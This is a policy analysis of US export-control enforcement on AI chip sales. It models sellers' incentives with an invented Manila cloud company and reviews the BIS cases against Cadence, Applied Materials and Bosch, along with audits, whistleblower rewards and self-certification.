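BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an unlawful sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), testimony to Congress by the bureau's head of enforcement. People who break the rules wilfully also face up to 20 years in prison and $1 million in criminal fines (*Export Controls Without Borders*, 2026).

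Suppose the seller of the $250 million worth of servers that Mayon Compute, the invented cloud company in Manila, wants knows that Mayon will rent most of the chips to a Chinese company. The sale therefore needs a licence, but the seller ships without one. The maximum fine under the law is $500 million. The seller's profit of 10%, or $25 million, and the 4% chance that BIS finds out are both invented numbers.

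expected gain = $25 million − (0.04 × $500 million) = $5 million

On average, the seller comes out ahead. It would break even if the chance of detection were 5%, and a bigger order would not change that, because the profit and the maximum fine grow together:

break-even chance of detection = profit margin ÷ (fine ÷ value of the sale)

| Fine | Seller with a 10% margin | Seller with a 70% margin |
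|---|---|---|
| Half the value of the sale | 20% | Over 100% |
| Twice the value (current maximum) | 5% | 35% |
| Four times the value (proposed in Congress) | 2.5% | 17.5% |

When chips are scarce, Nvidia loses very little by turning Mayon away, because it can sell the chips to somebody else. So although its gross margin is around 70%, far higher than a server maker's, it has less reason to make a doubtful sale than a distributor that has no other buyer.

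The calculation also leaves out penalties other than fines. BIS can bar a company from exporting, which would hurt a large manufacturer more than almost any fine. A front company has less to fear. Mayon, for example, has only $5 million of its own money, so it could not pay a $500 million fine.

### The advantage of not asking

Now suppose the seller thinks there is a 30% chance that the reseller behind Mayon's order is working for a Chinese company. Under the November 2026 rule, the seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" that the reseller is doing so.

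In this example, a thorough investigation costs $100,000 and, for simplicity, always uncovers the truth. If the customer turns out to be Chinese, the seller gives up the sale. A seller that doesn't investigate pays a fine only if BIS discovers the rental (again a 4% chance) and then proves that the seller deliberately avoided learning about it. The chance of proving that is 50%, which is also an invented number.

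- Investigating costs 0.3 × $25 million in lost profit, plus the $100,000, or $7.6 million on average.
- Not asking costs 0.3 × 0.04 × 0.5 × $500 million, or $3 million on average.

Not asking is therefore $4.6 million cheaper. Doubling the maximum fine would raise the cost of not asking to $6 million, which is still too low to change the seller's decision. If the chance of detection also doubled, not asking would cost $12 million, and the seller would do better to investigate.

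The EAR's rule against wilful blindness is supposed to remove this advantage, and BIS warns exporters in its guidance that a policy of avoiding bad news will usually make a penalty worse. But the EAR do not define "high probability" as a percentage, and 30% may not be enough, so a seller that ignores a risk of that size could be careless without breaking the rule. BIS also has to prove what the seller's staff were thinking, which is much easier if they wrote it down.

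### Recent cases in the chip industry

BIS has settled several cases with companies that supply the chip industry or make chips. The four below did not involve AI chips, but each depended on who the customer was.

| Company | Conduct | Payment | How the case came to light | Did the company disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Supplied chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | Over $140.6 million | Unclear; BIS subpoenaed records in 2021 | Apparently not |
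| Applied Materials | Sent chipmaking machines to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, through South Korea | $252.5 million | Unclear; prosecutors subpoenaed records in 2022 | Apparently not |
| Bosch | Sold sensors and software to Huawei | $36.2 million | The company found the problem | Yes |
| Exyte | Failed to prevent transfers to companies on the Entity List | $1.5 million | The company's disclosure | Yes |

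#### Cadence and Applied Materials

Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary exported design tools at least 59 times to a customer called CSCC, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025). The actual recipient was the National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015. BIS accused Cadence of acting with "reason to know, including awareness of a high probability", which makes the case a rare successful use of the wilful-blindness standard.

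Prosecutors had unusually good evidence. They cited a 2015 email in which a sales manager told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive. Cadence pleaded guilty to conspiracy, as Paul, Weiss' *US Software and Semiconductor Company Resolves Criminal and Civil Export Control Enforcement* reports. Its $95 million payment to BIS was the bureau's largest stand-alone corporate penalty in more than two years, according to Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* (2025).

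Applied Materials also left a written record. The day after BIS sent the company an "is informed" letter in 2020, a senior executive wrote that its Korean operations needed to go into "hyper drive", according to Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million BIS penalty*. BIS (2026) found that in 2021 and 2022 the company sent about $126 million worth of machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China. The company argued that the work in Korea had changed the machines' legal origin, but BIS rejected this and treated the route as evasion.

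BIS imposed the maximum fine. Applied may have made about $60 million on the machines, given its gross margin of just under 50%. On those figures, the fine would have deterred a company that considered only money if it thought BIS had at least a one-in-four chance of catching it. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) closed their own investigations without taking action, so the company faced no criminal charges despite the "hyper drive" message.

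#### Bosch

Two Bosch subsidiaries sold Huawei more than $70 million of products between 2020 and 2024. The products were made abroad, but the foreign direct product rule applied to them. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) found that Bosch's compliance staff were "ill-equipped" to interpret that rule, and that the company had missed several warnings from other businesses. Bosch reported itself before finishing its own investigation, and later added 66 people to its compliance staff. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

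BIS halved its penalty calculation because Bosch disclosed the sales and cooperated, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Bosch still paid about three times its $11.4 million profit. If BIS had discovered the sales itself, the maximum fine would have been over $140 million. Financially, disclosure was the better choice if Bosch expected the maximum fine and thought BIS had at least a one-in-four chance of finding out. If Bosch expected a fine of $72 million, BIS's figure before the reduction, the chance would have had to be at least one in two.

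Bosch's staff misread the rule, and a larger fine would not have helped them understand it. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* warns that fines are rising while the government has cut back on training and outreach. This is a particular problem for small data centres in Southeast Asia.

#### AI chip smugglers

Prosecutions over AI chips have mostly targeted individuals and small companies. Peters cited recent indictments in Texas and Florida. In the Texas case, prosecutors said a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and that workers had relabelled the chips with the name of a fake company. A Houston-area businessman and his company pleaded guilty. Prison is a more credible threat than a fine to such defendants if they are somewhere the United States can arrest them.

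### Higher fines and strict liability

Peters told Congress that current fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". A House bill would raise the maximum fine from twice the value of a sale to four times, and the fixed alternative from $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) to $1.2 million, according to Rep. Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44–0 in April 2026 (Congress Docket, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, 2025), and a matching Senate bill followed in June.

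The fixed amount makes little difference to the penalty for an illegal sale of AI servers. A single server costs $300,000 or more, so twice its price is already above $374,000. The increase would matter more for violations that don't involve a sale, such as a missing report.

Enforcement brings in more than it costs. BIS's enforcement arm had $87 million in funding in fiscal 2025 and generated about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But Cadence's payments were equal to about half of that total, so the income depends on a few large cases. The income is also a poor measure of success, because companies that obeyed the rules would pay nothing.

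Strict liability, punishing a violation regardless of what the company knew, would deal more directly with sellers who avoid asking questions. BIS can already impose it in civil cases when the need for a licence depends only on the destination or the buyer. Bosch had to pay although it maintained that its mistakes were not wilful. The November 2026 rule on remote access, however, has a knowledge condition.

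If BIS dropped that condition, it would no longer have to prove what Mayon's seller was thinking. The average cost of not asking would double to $6 million, still less than the $7.6 million cost of investigating. BIS could also punish a seller that Mayon had fooled with forged contracts. Some sellers would probably stop supplying whole countries, as Nvidia did in Southeast Asia when the rule came out.

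A fairer version would make the seller liable unless it could prove that it had carried out certain checks. British law similarly makes a company liable when someone bribes on its behalf, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Commerce may soon have a chance to consider such a legal defence. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) cites Chris McGuire, a former White House official, as saying that the defence bill would make Commerce require licences for remote access.

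### Who would audit the companies?

Outside auditors could make detection more likely without any change in the fines. Export-control settlements already use audits, but often let the company do them. Applied Materials must complete two internal audits and certify its compliance every year, and BIS can bar it from exporting for three years if it breaks the terms. (Tom's Hardware calls the audits external, but Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) and Supply Chain Dive both call them internal.)

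The audits are also slow. The first covers the 12 months from 1 January, apparently of 2026, and the report is due by 1 July 2027, according to Hoodline's *Santa Clara Chip Titan Hit With $252 Million China Export Penalty* (2026). BIS might not hear about a January shipment for 18 months. That delay may be acceptable for checking whether a company has repaired its compliance department, but it is far too long for stopping a smuggler who can move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers in a few weeks.

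Existing checks by outsiders aren't enough to make company reports reliable. Under BIS's licence conditions, laboratories test H200s bound for China, but they examine only the hardware. BIS also suggests that sellers send certified auditors to data centres, but doesn't require it.

An auditor who wanted to know who was using Mayon's chips would need:

- the seller's delivery records, obtained from the seller
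- access to the building, and the right to choose which servers to test
- contracts, bank records and billing logs
- permission to question the landlord, the lender and the reseller directly.

The auditor would also need a standard to judge Mayon against. The November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP would be a reasonable starting point. The auditor could then report whether there was good evidence that Chinese companies used less than that, instead of just declaring Mayon "compliant".

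If Mayon chose and paid the auditor, it could look for a lenient one, as a Super Micro manager allegedly did. If BIS paid, the audits would compete with its other work for money. It would be better for Mayon to pay a fee and for BIS to assign an auditor from an approved list. The auditor would send its report to both at the same time.

#### Lessons from financial audits

Public companies have needed outside auditors for decades, and some of the worst audit failures happened because auditors relied on their clients' documents. In 1938, investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had invented about $10 million of inventory in warehouses that its auditors had never visited. American auditors then began to attend inventory counts and to ask their clients' customers directly what they owed.

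Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion that was supposedly in Philippine banks turned out not to exist. Its auditor had accepted documents from third parties for years. When someone asked the banks, they replied that Wirecard was not a customer. An auditor at Mayon should likewise write directly to the reseller's customers and bank rather than accept copies of their letters from Mayon.

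Since the Enron scandal, a US board has inspected the firms that audit listed companies, and it can punish them for poor work. China refused to let the board inspect firms there until 2022, when Chinese companies were at risk of losing their American stock-market listings. BIS could similarly threaten to cut off access to chips. But it would first have to create a profession of chip auditors, because few people are trained in both export law and data-centre records.

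The comparison works less well for rented computing. An auditor can check a company's reported cash against its bank's records, but the name of the person using a chip may appear only in the records of a reseller that wants to hide it.

#### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare a country's records with what they find on the site. The basic calculation is:

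missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The country declares the first three figures, and inspectors check the closing stock by counting, weighing and sampling. The same calculation works for chips. If Mayon started the year with 4,000, received 800 and returned 60 faulty ones, it should have 4,740. If the auditor finds 4,700, Mayon has to explain the missing 40. Chips are easier to account for than uranium because an auditor can count them exactly, while uranium powder sticks to pipes and can't be weighed without some error.

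However, countries accept IAEA inspectors under treaties, and no treaty gives BIS, or an auditor working for it, the right to enter a data centre in Malaysia. An audit of Mayon would also miss any warehouse that Mayon had never mentioned. Before 1991, Iraq similarly pursued a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared.

For rented computing, an auditor could do the sum in chip-hours. Mayon's original 4,000 chips provide about 35 million chip-hours a year. If Mayon billed customers for 28 million and logged another 5 million as idle or under repair, about 2 million would be unaccounted for, equivalent to about 230 chips running all year for someone who does not appear in the billing records.

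But the sum cannot reveal a false name, because it would still be right if Mayon billed a Singapore reseller for every hour that a company in Shenzhen used. Nuclear inspectors mainly need to know that the material is still there, while export controls on rented chips depend on who used them.

### Paying whistleblowers

An employee of Mayon or the reseller might know the customer's real name. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay such people 10% to 30% of any fine BIS collected because of their information. For a fine the size of Applied Materials', that would be $25 million to $76 million.

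The Senate text of the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) would let informants report anonymously and would not require them to be American, although BIS could ask for their names before paying them. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. An employer that punished a whistleblower could have to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages.

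The SEC has a similar programme with the same percentages and has paid out more than $2 billion. It received nearly 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, more than half of them from two people. BIS would probably receive far fewer, but its small staff would have to assess each one within the deadline. The bill would let BIS ban people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible.

The rewards might also make companies more willing to report themselves. Bosch's choice depended partly on the chance that BIS would learn about the sales some other way. That chance would be much higher if any of several hundred employees could earn millions by reporting the sales.

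The bill has several weaknesses, though:

- Rewards come only from fines that BIS collects. A tip that stopped a shipment or sent a smuggler to prison might earn nothing, and neither would one about a front company with no money. The bill's introduction to the programme also mentions seized property, but its formula for rewards counts only fines.
- Compliance staff and internal auditors, who often know the most, generally could not claim a reward until 120 days after raising the problem inside the company. There are exceptions, including when they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation.
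- The protection against dismissal depends on American courts. It would be little help to an engineer in Johor, and still less to one in Shenzhen, who might face prosecution in China for talking to BIS.

Congress could easily fix the first problem by adding a share of seized property or a fixed reward for preventing a shipment. The bill also doesn't expressly exclude people who took part in a violation, so a broker could have a reason to turn in his partners.

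The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved its own version in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). Shepardson and Freifeld list chip measures in the December defence bill, and neither this bill nor the one on higher fines is among them.

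### The case for self-certification

Despite these problems, BIS relies on companies' own statements, mainly because a signed form costs almost nothing. A form can also accompany every sale, whereas BIS makes only about one end-use check for every 20 licence applications, and many exports need no application. Visiting every buyer would delay thousands of harmless orders and take inspectors away from the suspicious ones.

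False statements also help prosecutors, because it can be hard to prove that Mayon's director knew where the chips would end up, and easier to prove that he signed a statement naming a customer that did not exist. Singapore's fraud charges over server purchases rest on alleged false statements of this kind. A written question also makes it harder for a customer to claim later that nobody asked.

This only works if the statement is specific. "To the best of our knowledge, no barred party will use these chips" is hard to disprove, while a list of serial numbers, addresses and the ten largest customers is much easier to check, especially if the buyer must update it and agree to inspections.

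Random audits would make such statements more reliable. Suppose auditors examined one in ten large orders and found the hidden Chinese customer whenever there was one. In the Mayon example, the chance of detection would rise from 4% to about 14%. Even with today's fines, not asking would then cost the seller $10.2 million on average, more than investigating would. If the auditors found only half of the hidden customers, not asking would cost $6.6 million on average and would still be cheaper than investigating.
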